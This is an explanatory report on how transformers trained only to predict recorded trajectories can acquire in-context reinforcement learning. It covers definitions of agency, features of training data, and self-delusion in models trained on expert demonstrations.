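# When sequence prediction on trajectories without agents yields in-context reinforcement learning

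## Sequence prediction, reinforcement learning and learning in context

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of a trained neural network to get better at an unfamiliar task by trial and error while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The network receives a record of its earlier attempts as input and uses it to do better on later ones. Some networks with this ability were never trained to maximize reward, only to predict the next item in recorded sequences, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Predicting sequences and pursuing reward look like different tasks, so how training for one can produce the other needs explaining. The explanation also matters for AI safety, because people may assume that a model trained only to predict will have no goals.

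### Predicting the next item

Most of the networks in question are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of items (words, sensor readings, moves in a game, rewards) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every item that could come next. It does this with attention, a computation that combines information from different positions. The attention is causal, meaning that the output at a position depends only on the items up to that position, so the item being predicted cannot affect the prediction.

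Training lowers a quantity called the negative log-likelihood. For a single item it is

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the item that actually came next in the record and p is the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right item a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that item. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adds up these losses over many sequences and shifts the weights, a little at a time, to make the total smaller. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the recorded item was a good move or a bad one.

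A transformer's context window is the maximum number of items it can take in at once, and the items inside the window are its context. Older items affect the output only if a summary of them is put back into the context. In-context learning means that the model predicts later items better because of the earlier ones, with no change to its weights. For example, a model may predict the eleventh line of an unfamiliar code well because it has read the first ten. It loses this ability when the context is cleared.

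### Acting for reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn from the results of actions. A standard small example, Dark Room, illustrates its vocabulary. A player moves around a grid of 100 squares, one of which is an invisible goal. The state is the square where the player stands. An action is a move in one of four directions, or staying put. The reward is 1 for each step the player spends on the goal and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

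An episode is one run of fixed length, after which the player goes back to the start. The return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the goal is six steps away. A player who walks straight there and stays has a return of 15, while one who reaches the goal by chance at step 17 and stays has a return of 4.

Formally, such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each state and action, and where episodes start. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Many definitions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates its purpose with a racing game that gives a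 reward of 1 at the finish line and nothing before. Without discounting, a slow finish would count as much as a fast one. In Dark Room, moving the goal changes only the reward function, so each goal square makes a different task.

The multi-armed bandit is simpler still, because there is nowhere to move. The player chooses among several levers, called arms, and each gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player does not know. This task still has the central difficulty of reinforcement learning. On each pull, the player must choose between a little-tried arm that might turn out to be better (exploration) and the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). Researchers often score a player by regret, the difference between what the best arm would have earned and what the player's choices earned.

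A reinforcement learning algorithm has to turn experience into better choices. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes such an algorithm in general terms as a mapping from histories to probabilities over actions. A transformer that predicts the next action from a record of states, actions and rewards is also such a mapping, so its form allows it to be a reinforcement learning algorithm. This does not show that training on a given set of records will make it one.

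### Four conditions

Definitions of in-context reinforcement learning vary in strictness. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts imitation among the algorithms that a network might run on its context. That is too broad for this report, because a model that copies an expert need not learn from its own successes and failures. On the stricter definition, a model shows in-context reinforcement learning when its weights are frozen, the task did not occur in training, the context consists of the model's own actions and the rewards that followed, and the return rises from one episode to the next because of that context.

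Dark Room can test whether a model meets these conditions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses 80 of the 100 goal squares for training and holds out the other 20. A model that meets the conditions would explore in its first episode with a held-out goal, find the reward at some point, and go more or less directly to the same square in later episodes.

The condition about the model's own actions separates two ways of using a trained model. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) call them offline and online deployment in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*. In offline deployment, the model receives a finished record of the task and acts based on it. In online deployment, the context starts empty. The model picks an action, the environment returns a reward, and both go into the context before the next choice. Only online deployment tests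 trial and error, because the model must explore to get information about actions it hasn't tried.

The words "because of them" matter because scores can rise as the context grows even when the rewards in it are not the cause. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports this in language models. The models repeatedly attempted programming problems and text-based science tasks, with their past attempts and scores in the prompt, and did clearly better than models without any record. Flipping the scores, so that good attempts carried bad marks, left the improvement almost unchanged. Randomizing the scores or leaving them out also made little difference. In a tighter comparison that held the past attempts fixed, true scores led to better results than both random and flipped ones in only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs. These were general language models, so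 the result does not automatically carry over to transformers trained on reinforcement learning records, but it does mean that a control is needed to tell whether rewards caused a rise in scores.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) proposes a suitable test, which is to keep the present observation the same, swap the history, and check whether the choice of action changes in the direction the new history supports. In Dark Room, the player should move up and left if the history has the reward in the top left corner, and down and right if it has the reward in the bottom right.

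All four conditions concern behaviour and do not specify what the network computes internally. Chen and Du's group tested the popular idea that such transformers behave like an ideal Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every possible version of the task and updates it correctly. In a bandit with fixed arms, the order of past pulls should not affect an ideal learner's choices. When the group altered contexts in ways that should make no difference, the transformers' choice probabilities shifted, even where their performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method. A model can apparently meet the behavioural conditions without carrying out ideal Bayesian updating.

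### Neighbouring abilities

Copying a good demonstration is the behavior most easily mistaken for in-context reinforcement learning. Roboticists call it in-context imitation learning, and *A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026) treats it as next-item prediction with an expert's demonstration in the prompt. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor trained to fill in missing values in tables of numbers, with no robot data. The researchers turned one expert demonstration into a table in which each row paired the robot's camera and joint readings at one moment with the expert's next action. Without further training, the predictor then controlled a simulated robot on the same task from new starting positions and succeeded 62.7% of the time on average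 across three sets of tasks. With five demonstrations, it succeeded 81.3% of the time.

This meets the conditions of frozen weights and an unseen task, but not the condition on the source of the context. The table holds the expert's actions and stays fixed while the robot moves, so failed attempts aren't recorded and there is no reason for the tenth attempt to go better than the first. The gain from one demonstration to five came from more work by the expert. When Xu and colleagues kept the opening scene the same and changed only the demonstration, the robot completed whichever goal the demonstration showed in 75.6% of runs, so the goal came from the prompt. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes robots that adapt to the results of their own interaction from robots that follow supplied teaching, though it notes that one model can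 do both.

Recognition of a familiar task is harder to rule out. A model that has memorised the 80 training goals in Dark Room could, when tested on one of them, visit the remembered squares until it receives a reward and then return to that square in every later episode. Its return would rise with frozen weights and a context drawn from its own experience, even though the task was not new. On a held-out goal, the same strategy could lead it to settle on a remembered square nearby. Moeini and colleagues mention the hypothesis that many early systems worked this way, identifying the training task most similar to the new one and acting as if they were in it.

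*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) draws a parallel distinction for language models, between task recognition and task learning. A model shown film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" can recognize that the task is to judge sentiment, and do it well, without learning anything from which label goes with which review. That would explain an earlier result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), where replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones lowered performance only slightly. *JEDI* (2026) makes the same point for robots, that a success rate alone does not show what a policy takes from its context.

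Whether a model recalls its training tasks or learns new ones in context seems to depend on how varied the training data is, at least in simple settings. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on varying numbers of regression problems. With up to about 64 different problems in training, the model treated every new problem as if it had to be one of the old ones. Above that number, it came close to ridge regression, a general-purpose method, and could solve problems it had not seen in training. The figure of 64 is specific to that set-up. Unseen tasks also vary in how much they differ from the training tasks. A new goal square in a known room is a mild test. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) describes a harder one, in which the best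 arms in the test bandits are the opposite of the best arms in training, so relying on remembered answers would hurt performance.

The third neighbour is in-context regression. The prompt contains pairs of numbers, x and y, produced by a hidden rule, and the model predicts y for a new x. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) counts this as real learning in context when the model adapts to the new rule instead of relying on rules memorised in training. Such a model meets the criteria of frozen weights and an unseen task. But it takes no actions, its predictions do not affect which pair comes next, and there is no reward that could rise.

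The same gap between predicting and acting remains when the hidden rule is the physics of a world in which an agent could act. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested a frozen model on combinations of movement rules that it had seen only individually in training. Its accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with 256 observed transitions. The added context helps the model predict what each action would do, but the model still doesn't choose an action. Reaching goals required adding a planner that searches for actions with good predicted results. When the training data contains no agent, in-context regression is therefore the main ability to distinguish from in-context reinforcement learning. For example, weather records could plausibly teach a model to predict from context without teaching it to act for reward.

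### Two ways to train

Researchers produce in-context reinforcement learning by two routes. In reinforcement pretraining, reward drives the changes to the weights. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is an early, clear example. It used a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The network received its past actions and rewards as input and kept its memory across several episodes of the same task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over all of those episodes, on many randomly drawn tasks. Because the total includes later episodes, early exploration can raise it by helping the network earn more reward later. Slow learning in the weights thus produces a fast learner that runs in the network's memory, which explains the name.

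On bandits with five arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected an average total reward of 78.7, compared with 49.9 for random pulling and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method with optimality guarantees for a closely related version of the problem. In small mazes that were not in the training set, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Later episodes took between 42 and 44 steps, perhaps because the network had trained on series of only two episodes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a parallel project, stresses that the procedure the network learns to run can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained it.

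In supervised pretraining, the weights change only to make given actions more probable. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss as

−log π(A | S, H)

where A is the target action, S the present state, H the history so far, and π the probability that the model assigns. This is the negative log-likelihood from before, applied to actions. The target may be the action that somebody recorded. Algorithm distillation, the best-known method of this kind, takes it from the full training record of another agent.

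The target may instead be a label added afterwards. The decision-pretrained transformer, which Chen and colleagues examined, is trained to predict such labels. Its histories can come from completely random play, but each is labelled with the optimal action for its task. Someone must already have solved the task to write these labels, so a data set can contain an optimiser's work even when its histories look agent-free. Chen and colleagues also built a variant that drops the labels and predicts the next recorded action and reward, and they note that it needs expert histories to train on.

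Duan's group also briefly tried supervised learning. On the hardest bandit problems, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network trained by reinforcement learning scored 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same type of network to predict the choices in records of the Gittins method, it performed as well as the method itself. This type of network was therefore capable of matching the Gittins index, and on this problem it learned better from prediction than from reward.

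Wang and colleagues are not surprised that supervised pretraining works when the records show learning algorithms, because the network is only doing what it was trained to do. They find reinforcement pretraining more puzzling, because nobody tells the network to run a learning algorithm. For one simplified case, a transformer that estimates how much reward a state will lead to, they proved that running a classic learning algorithm layer by layer is among the best possible solutions to the training problem. Pursuing reward as a goal, however, would be more surprising in a network trained only to predict, because its loss does not favor earning reward. Reinforcement pretraining changes the weights to earn more reward, which is an obvious reason for a network to act for reward, whatever its data look like.

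The question is whether the recorded data used in supervised pretraining must contain an agent, or even a learner, for a transformer to become able to improve by trial and error. If a learner is necessary, the records have to show somebody getting better at tasks. If an agent is enough, records of steady competence would do. It may also be that neither is needed, and that a transformer could gain this ability from training on random moves, or on processes such as the weather that choose nothing for the sake of a result, though deciding exactly what counts as an agent takes some care. The answer would determine which training data we could expect to produce a model that only predicts.

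## What counts as a trajectory without an agent

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell agents from other processes, and these give different results even in ordinary cases. Five cases show the differences: a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, a thermostat, natural selection, a walker who picks every step at random, and an expert whose moves start as pure noise and become steadily less noisy. Researchers use experts of this last kind to make training data for in-context reinforcement learning.

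### Comparing explanations of a record

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people can explain a system mechanically, or can treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a contest between two hypotheses about the same record. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal together with the best policy for reaching it, plus some rate of mistakes. Each hypothesis averages over many specific devices or agents, and so gives the recorded outputs some probability. If both start with even odds, then

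P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the recorded outputs under the agent hypothesis and M_d their probability under the device hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their devices could react only to the cell in front of them and to their own last move. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps had a negative log-likelihood of 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, so it was almost certainly a device. One that went straight to the magenta balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. The classification also depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered, so a system that changed its target midway was classified as an agent only if the agent hypothesis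 allowed changes of goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a scale. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. The score measures how much better an observer predicts the moves by assuming that the mouse wants the cheese than by guessing at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. An observer can estimate the score from trajectories alone.

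### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that Orseau's group considered only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

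They also use a mouse to show how the test works. The mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right one 90% of the time. Ice makes the mouse slip in the opposite direction on a quarter of its attempts. An experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and lets it learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants the cheese should now set off to the left. The experimenter then makes the mouse's moves have no effect. If its choices still respond to changes in the ice or the cheese, something other than the consequences must be driving them.

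The test's disadvantage is that it needs experiments. Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available and leave finding agents from observation alone to future work. Nobody can run an experiment, such as changing the ice, on a file of finished trajectories. Someone who knows how the trajectories were generated may be able to work out what their source would have done in a changed environment, but the records alone may not be enough to tell.

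### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any test for agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires deciding what counts as meeting it, and they call the set of these decisions a reference frame.

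The goal condition shows the difficulty most clearly. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if that were its goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Adaptation is no easier to define. A fixed policy may count as adapting because it takes different actions in different states, or as not adapting because it always takes the same action, or chooses with the same probabilities, in a given state.

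McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that, in their framework, every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Finding a goal that fits a record is therefore not enough to show that an agent produced it. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their results depend on which variables the observer puts in the model.

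Some frames are still more useful than others. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's suggestion of treating a system as an agent when that helps to explain it, but they leave the choice of frame open. For training data, whoever writes the file has already made much of that choice. For example, a log of room temperatures is a passive record, but adding a column for the thermostat's switch makes it a record of observations and actions.

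### The five cases

The ball in the bowl is fairly clearly not an agent. *The ground of optimization* counts it as an optimizing system, meaning one that moves towards a small set of end states from many starting points, even after a disturbance. If someone nudges the ball, it still rolls to the bottom. But the essay treats agents as a narrower class, noting that a tiny change to a robot's memory can give the robot a new target, while no comparable change sends the ball somewhere else. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, a falling stone. Newton's laws predict the stone's path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the path's shape. The ball also fails Kenton and colleagues' test, since it would not look for another way to the same spot if someone turned the bowl over.

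Thermostats divide opinion much more. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the border between device and agent, because "If it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that Russell and Norvig's well-known AI textbook classifies agents broadly enough to include thermostats. However, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that a thermostat merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives. Kenton and colleagues imagine rewiring the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so they conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would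 have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

*Discovering Agents* treats a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions started to have different effects. It counts the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because a frozen policy does not adapt in this way. Records of a fixed expert walking straight to a goal therefore come from a non-agent on this definition, although the method of Orseau and colleagues would probably classify the expert as an agent. A frozen model with in-context reinforcement learning would be an exception. If someone reversed its controls and it corrected for this after a few bad episodes, it would count as an agent without any change to its weights.

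Natural selection is a borderline case. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) denies that high fitness is a real goal of evolution, because evolution has no foresight. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise says that a process without purposes cannot itself have agency. Yet populations change when the effects of their traits change, which resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *agency from a causal perspective*, treat this as a slow form of adaptation, and compare a species that grows warmer fur over many generations to a person who puts on a coat. In a mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a mistaken evaluator sets the target that individuals learn towards, so they settle on the wrong behaviour. The population still recovers, because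 selection responds to actual reproductive success.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that species appear to improve because people define a species by its survivors and exclude the failures. Similarly, a training set of DNA contains genomes produced by selection, but it omits most of the variants that failed and the order in which they were tried.

The random walker is the most widely agreed example of a non-agent. Changing the effects of its steps would not change how it picks them, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniformly random policy scores zero on their scale. Orseau and colleagues gave a random walk of 100 steps a probability of 0.92 of coming from a device. However, the device hypothesis fit only slightly better than the agent hypothesis, and neither explained the walk. They scored 141.6 and 144.1 respectively, where lower is better, while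 giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6.

The expert with fading noise comes from *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023). They wanted data that looked like learning histories without training a reinforcement learning agent on every task. For a version of Dark Room with 81 squares, they wrote an oracle, a program that knows where the hidden goal is and walks there. Each move is random with probability ε, and otherwise the oracle chooses it. ε starts at 1 and falls after every move, and the last tenth of the data has no noise. The return rises over the record much as it would for a learner, even though the program that generates the data doesn't learn.

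If the moves of the mouse that always finds the cheese were mixed with noise in this way, it would score 0 with full noise, 0.19 with 40% noise and 0.69 with none. Orseau and colleagues model agents with a fixed error rate, so none of their agents would match the whole record, though the late moves towards the goal would probably still make an agent the more likely explanation. On the definition of Kenton and colleagues, whether the record comes from an agent depends on how the oracle works. An oracle that follows fixed directions would walk the wrong way if someone reversed the controls, while one that recomputes its route would adjust. In both cases the noise would fade on schedule, whether or not the moves earned reward.

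### Five features of a data set

Even if everyone agreed on what an agent is, whether an agent produced the data would be a poor way to sort training data. It would group weather records with random play, although only random play contains actions. It could also group a fixed expert's records with a learner's, although only the learner's contain trial and error.

A more basic problem is that the training loss depends only on the recorded sequences. Suppose one player follows a fixed route through a maze, and another would have changed route if the maze had changed, but it never did. If their records are identical, training on either set gives the same model, even though only the second player is an agent in the sense of Kenton and colleagues. A source's ability to adapt can affect the model only if it changed the recorded sequences. It is therefore more useful to ask five more concrete questions.

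If the data doesn't include actions, a model may learn how a world changes, but it gets no examples of choosing an action. What counts as an action can depend on how the process is described. *The ground of optimization* gives a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping down the slope of an error function. The program's first guess is 1 and its next is 1.004. Someone recording the run could treat each new guess as an action.

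**Does the data include feedback on outcomes?** A model needs some sign of which attempts went well, but it doesn't have to be a numerical reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) adapted the decision-pretrained transformer to contexts that contain preferences between pieces of behaviour instead of rewards, and the model still generalized well to new tasks.

Actions taken in the same state must vary widely within a single task. Experts with different goals may leave the same square in different directions, but if each always leaves it the same way, the data don't show what the other moves would have done in that task. This variety has a drawback for a model that only copies recorded actions. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) points out that such a model's results depend heavily on how good those actions were. Training a transformer to estimate the value of actions instead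 gave better results on random and suboptimal data, though gaps in the data's coverage remained a limitation.

**Do later actions depend on earlier rewards?** If an early reward were changed and the source run again, a learner would behave differently afterward, but the expert with fading noise would not. Early rewards still help predict the expert's later actions, because the hidden goal determines both. If a random move earns a reward on some square, for example, the expert will later head for that square. A model trained only on the records can use this correlation even though the reward did not cause the later moves. Zisman and colleagues found that models trained on such data improve on unseen goals, so the source apparently need not respond to reward.

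**Does a hidden task differ between sequences?** If the goal is always on the same square, a model can store that location in its weights and doesn't need to infer it from the context. Zisman and colleagues trained on 65 goals and tested on 16 others. Data without actions can also have a hidden task that differs between sequences, for instance when each sequence follows a different physical law.

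The table applies the five questions to six kinds of data. "Optimiser traces" are records of a program searching for a good solution. The column on earlier rewards describes what drives the source, not what a model could infer from the records.

| Data | Actions included? | Rewards included? | Actions vary widely in the same state? | Later actions depend on earlier rewards? | Hidden task differs between sequences? |
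|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible, if the underlying rule varies |
| Random-behaviour data | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | Possible, if the designer varies the task |
| Fixed experts | Yes | Usually | Little or not at all | No | Possible, if the designer varies the task |
| Noise-scheduled experts | Yes | Yes | Widely at first, little at the end | No | Yes, in the Dark Room data |
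| Optimiser traces | Yes, if each proposed solution counts | Yes, if the trace keeps the scores | Depends on the program | Usually | Possible, if each run has its own problem |
| Learning histories | Yes | Yes | Usually more at first than later | Yes | Yes, when they cover many tasks |

Some entries for optimiser traces depend on the program. In what *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) calls procedure-based evolution, a fixed rule selects earlier candidates and generates new ones from them, and scores guide later rounds, so the program's actions depend directly on reward. Gradient descent uses the slope of the error function rather than its value, and a plain version always takes the same step from a given point, so its actions there do not vary.

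Learning histories have all five features, at least when they cover many tasks. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes them from standard algorithms such as PPO, which changes a policy in response to the rewards it earns. Noise-scheduled experts differ mainly in that they don't respond to reward, and they are easier to produce. *Vintix* (2025) extends noise scheduling to continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint.

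A single data set can also combine two rows. When a decision-pretrained transformer trains on random histories labelled with optimal actions, its context belongs in the random behaviour row and its training target in the fixed experts row.

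## Why a predictor repeats the behaviour in its data

If a transformer learns to predict the moves of processes that ignore reward, there is a fairly simple reason to expect its own moves to ignore reward too. The argument has four premises:

1. Training brings the model close to the best possible predictor of its data. This predictor gives each action the average of the probabilities that the source policies would give it, weighted by how well each source explains the context.
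2. None of the source policies responds to reward.
3. The rewards in the context do not shift weight between sources that act differently.
4. The user draws the model's actions directly from its predicted probabilities.

If all four premises hold, the rewards in the context have no effect on the model's actions, which rules out in-context reinforcement learning. The premise about weights is easy to overlook, but it is needed because rewards can be evidence of which source produced the trajectory even when no source's actions depend on them.

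### The weighted average

Suppose someone makes each training sequence by picking a source at random and recording what happens. A source here means a policy together with the task it faces, such as an expert in Dark Room with the goal on one particular square. The overall probability of a sequence is then the average of its probabilities under the different sources, weighted by how common each source is. The expected negative log-likelihood is lowest when the model's probabilities match these. Dividing the probability of a history followed by an action by the probability of the history alone gives the prediction for that action:

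p(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) πₛ(a | h)

where h is the history, πₛ(a | h) is the probability that source s would take action a next, and P(s | h) is the weight of source s. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to how common the source is, multiplied by the probability that it would have produced the history.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that such an average adapts to the history, because sources that fit it badly lose weight. The predictions therefore approach those of the true source. Not knowing the source adds at most −log P(s) to the loss over a whole sequence, where P(s) is how common the true source is. With two equally common sources, the extra loss is at most 0.69 nats, however long the sequence is.

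The formula has no term for how much reward an action earns. Rewards can affect the prediction only if a source policy responds to them, or if they are more likely under one source than another and so change the weights.

### One bandit, three data sets

Suppose a bandit has two arms, A and B. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and each is equally likely to be the better arm. The first pull was of arm A, and it gave no reward. This happens 20% of the time if A is the better arm and 80% if it is the worse one, so B is now the better arm with probability 0.8. Pulling B next would give an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and pulling A again would give 0.32.

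A well-trained predictor's next action depends on whose pulls it was trained on. The last column averages over many runs that start with an empty context.

| Training data | Probability of B after A paid nothing | Probability of B after A paid 1 | Average reward per pull, from the second pull on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pulls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experts who know the better arm | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
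| Learners that stay after a win and switch after a loss | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |

When pulls are random, a failed pull changes the odds on which arm is better, but the player chooses the same way whichever arm is better. The average probability of pulling each arm is therefore 0.5, however long the game lasts.

The experts always pull the better arm, so when the model sees a pull of A, it puts all its weight on A being better. The missing reward doesn't change this, because even the better arm gives no reward one time in five. The model therefore keeps pulling A forever. Starting from an empty context, it picks its first arm at random and never switches, so its average reward per pull is 0.8 in half of its runs and 0.2 in the other half. The overall average is 0.5, which is no higher than that of a model trained on random pulls, even though the experts in its data always chose correctly.

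The learners start on a random arm and then follow their rule, which makes them stay with probability 0.8 on the better arm and switch with probability 0.8 on the worse one. A model that copies them is therefore on the better arm 80% of the time from the second pull on, for an average reward of 0.68 per pull. Its average reward doesn't improve after that, because the rule uses only the last pull. A player that used the whole record could approach 0.8, so the model has also copied the rule's limitation.

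### Self-delusion

The model trained on experts would be predicting correctly if an expert had made the first pull, because A would then be the better arm. But the model made that pull itself, by chance, and then treated it as an expert's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert's choices picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is one half.

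Some loss is unavoidable here because the model starts with no information about where the prize is. Self-delusion is the further error of treating the model's own action as evidence of the prize's location. The expert's action is evidence because the location caused it, but the location has no influence on an action the model samples.

Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own actions as interventions. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, as opposed to observing the value it takes by itself, and the notation for it is do(a). For a single action a followed by reward r, the two ways of updating the weights are

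observed: P(s | a, r) ∝ P(s) P(a | s) P(r | s, a)

intervened: P(s | do(a), r) ∝ P(s) P(r | s, a)

The intervention drops the factor P(a | s), the evidence from the action, and keeps the evidence from the reward. In the two-armed bandit, the model would then give B a 0.8 probability of being the better arm after the failed pull. Since an expert would pull the better arm, the model would pull B with probability 0.8. This is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis with its current probability and acts as if it were true. The second pull would earn about 0.61 on average, less than the switching learners earn, but the average reward from later pulls would keep rising towards 0.8.

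A five-armed bandit shows why further play does not correct the error. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%, but a model that treats its own pull as evidence raises it to 33%. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six, and the missing reward divides them by only three. Each pull therefore raises the model's probability that the pulled arm is best, even when it gives no reward.

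Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with this error, and in two of them the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five rewards. In the three runs where past pulls counted as interventions, the model was almost always on the best arm by the last five pulls.

This example also violates the premise about weights. The expert never responds to rewards, but the model does. If arm 3 had given a reward, its probability of being the best arm would have risen to 82%. The model's average reward rises from 0.35 on the first pull to 0.36 on the second. A predictor trained on error-prone experts can therefore improve slightly by trial and error, even though none of those experts did.

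More records of the same kind don't cure self-delusion. The records accurately show that an expert's pulls reveal the better arm, and a model that learns this more precisely will be more confident when it wrongly reads its own pulls the same way. Ortega and colleagues say that the bias remains regardless of how much data there is or how expressive the model is. In their remedy, counterfactual teaching, the model picks its own action during training, and that action goes into its history. An expert who knows the task then shows what they would have done, and the loss applies to the expert's action.

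This requires an expert who is present during training. If the model learns from finished recordings, its action will sometimes differ from the recorded one, and the recording doesn't show what would have followed the model's action. Continuing with another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't solve the problem, since the expert in that recording may have faced a different task. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning to act from recordings alone an open problem that needs assumptions about the hidden facts.

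Another remedy is to train the model further on its own attempts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tried this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were the same in every game. The other five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew them. The model's forecasts of whether the lock would open differed from the true probabilities by 1.39 on a standard measure of divergence. After the model trained on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the divergence fell to 0.18, but the rate at which it found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

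It may be simpler to make sure that the demonstrator knows no more than the model. *RAIL* (2026) reports that four imitation methods matched or came close to their teachers in four environments once student and teacher had the same information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play two maze games seeing only their immediate surroundings, while the recordings kept the full view. These players had to explore, and models trained on their games did better on new levels than models trained on the games of fully informed players. In the paper's theory, one part of the error on new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator knows about the task and m counts the tasks in the training recordings. Neither experiment isolates self-delusion, because the records of fully informed experts also lack exploration for a model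 to copy.

The error is small when observations reveal the hidden facts. For example, once a player in Dark Room has found the reward, the goal's location is certain and earlier moves can't add false evidence. The error doesn't arise when the source chooses its actions from the recorded history alone, as the switching learners do, because those actions contain no information that the model lacks.

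### What supervised pretraining recovers

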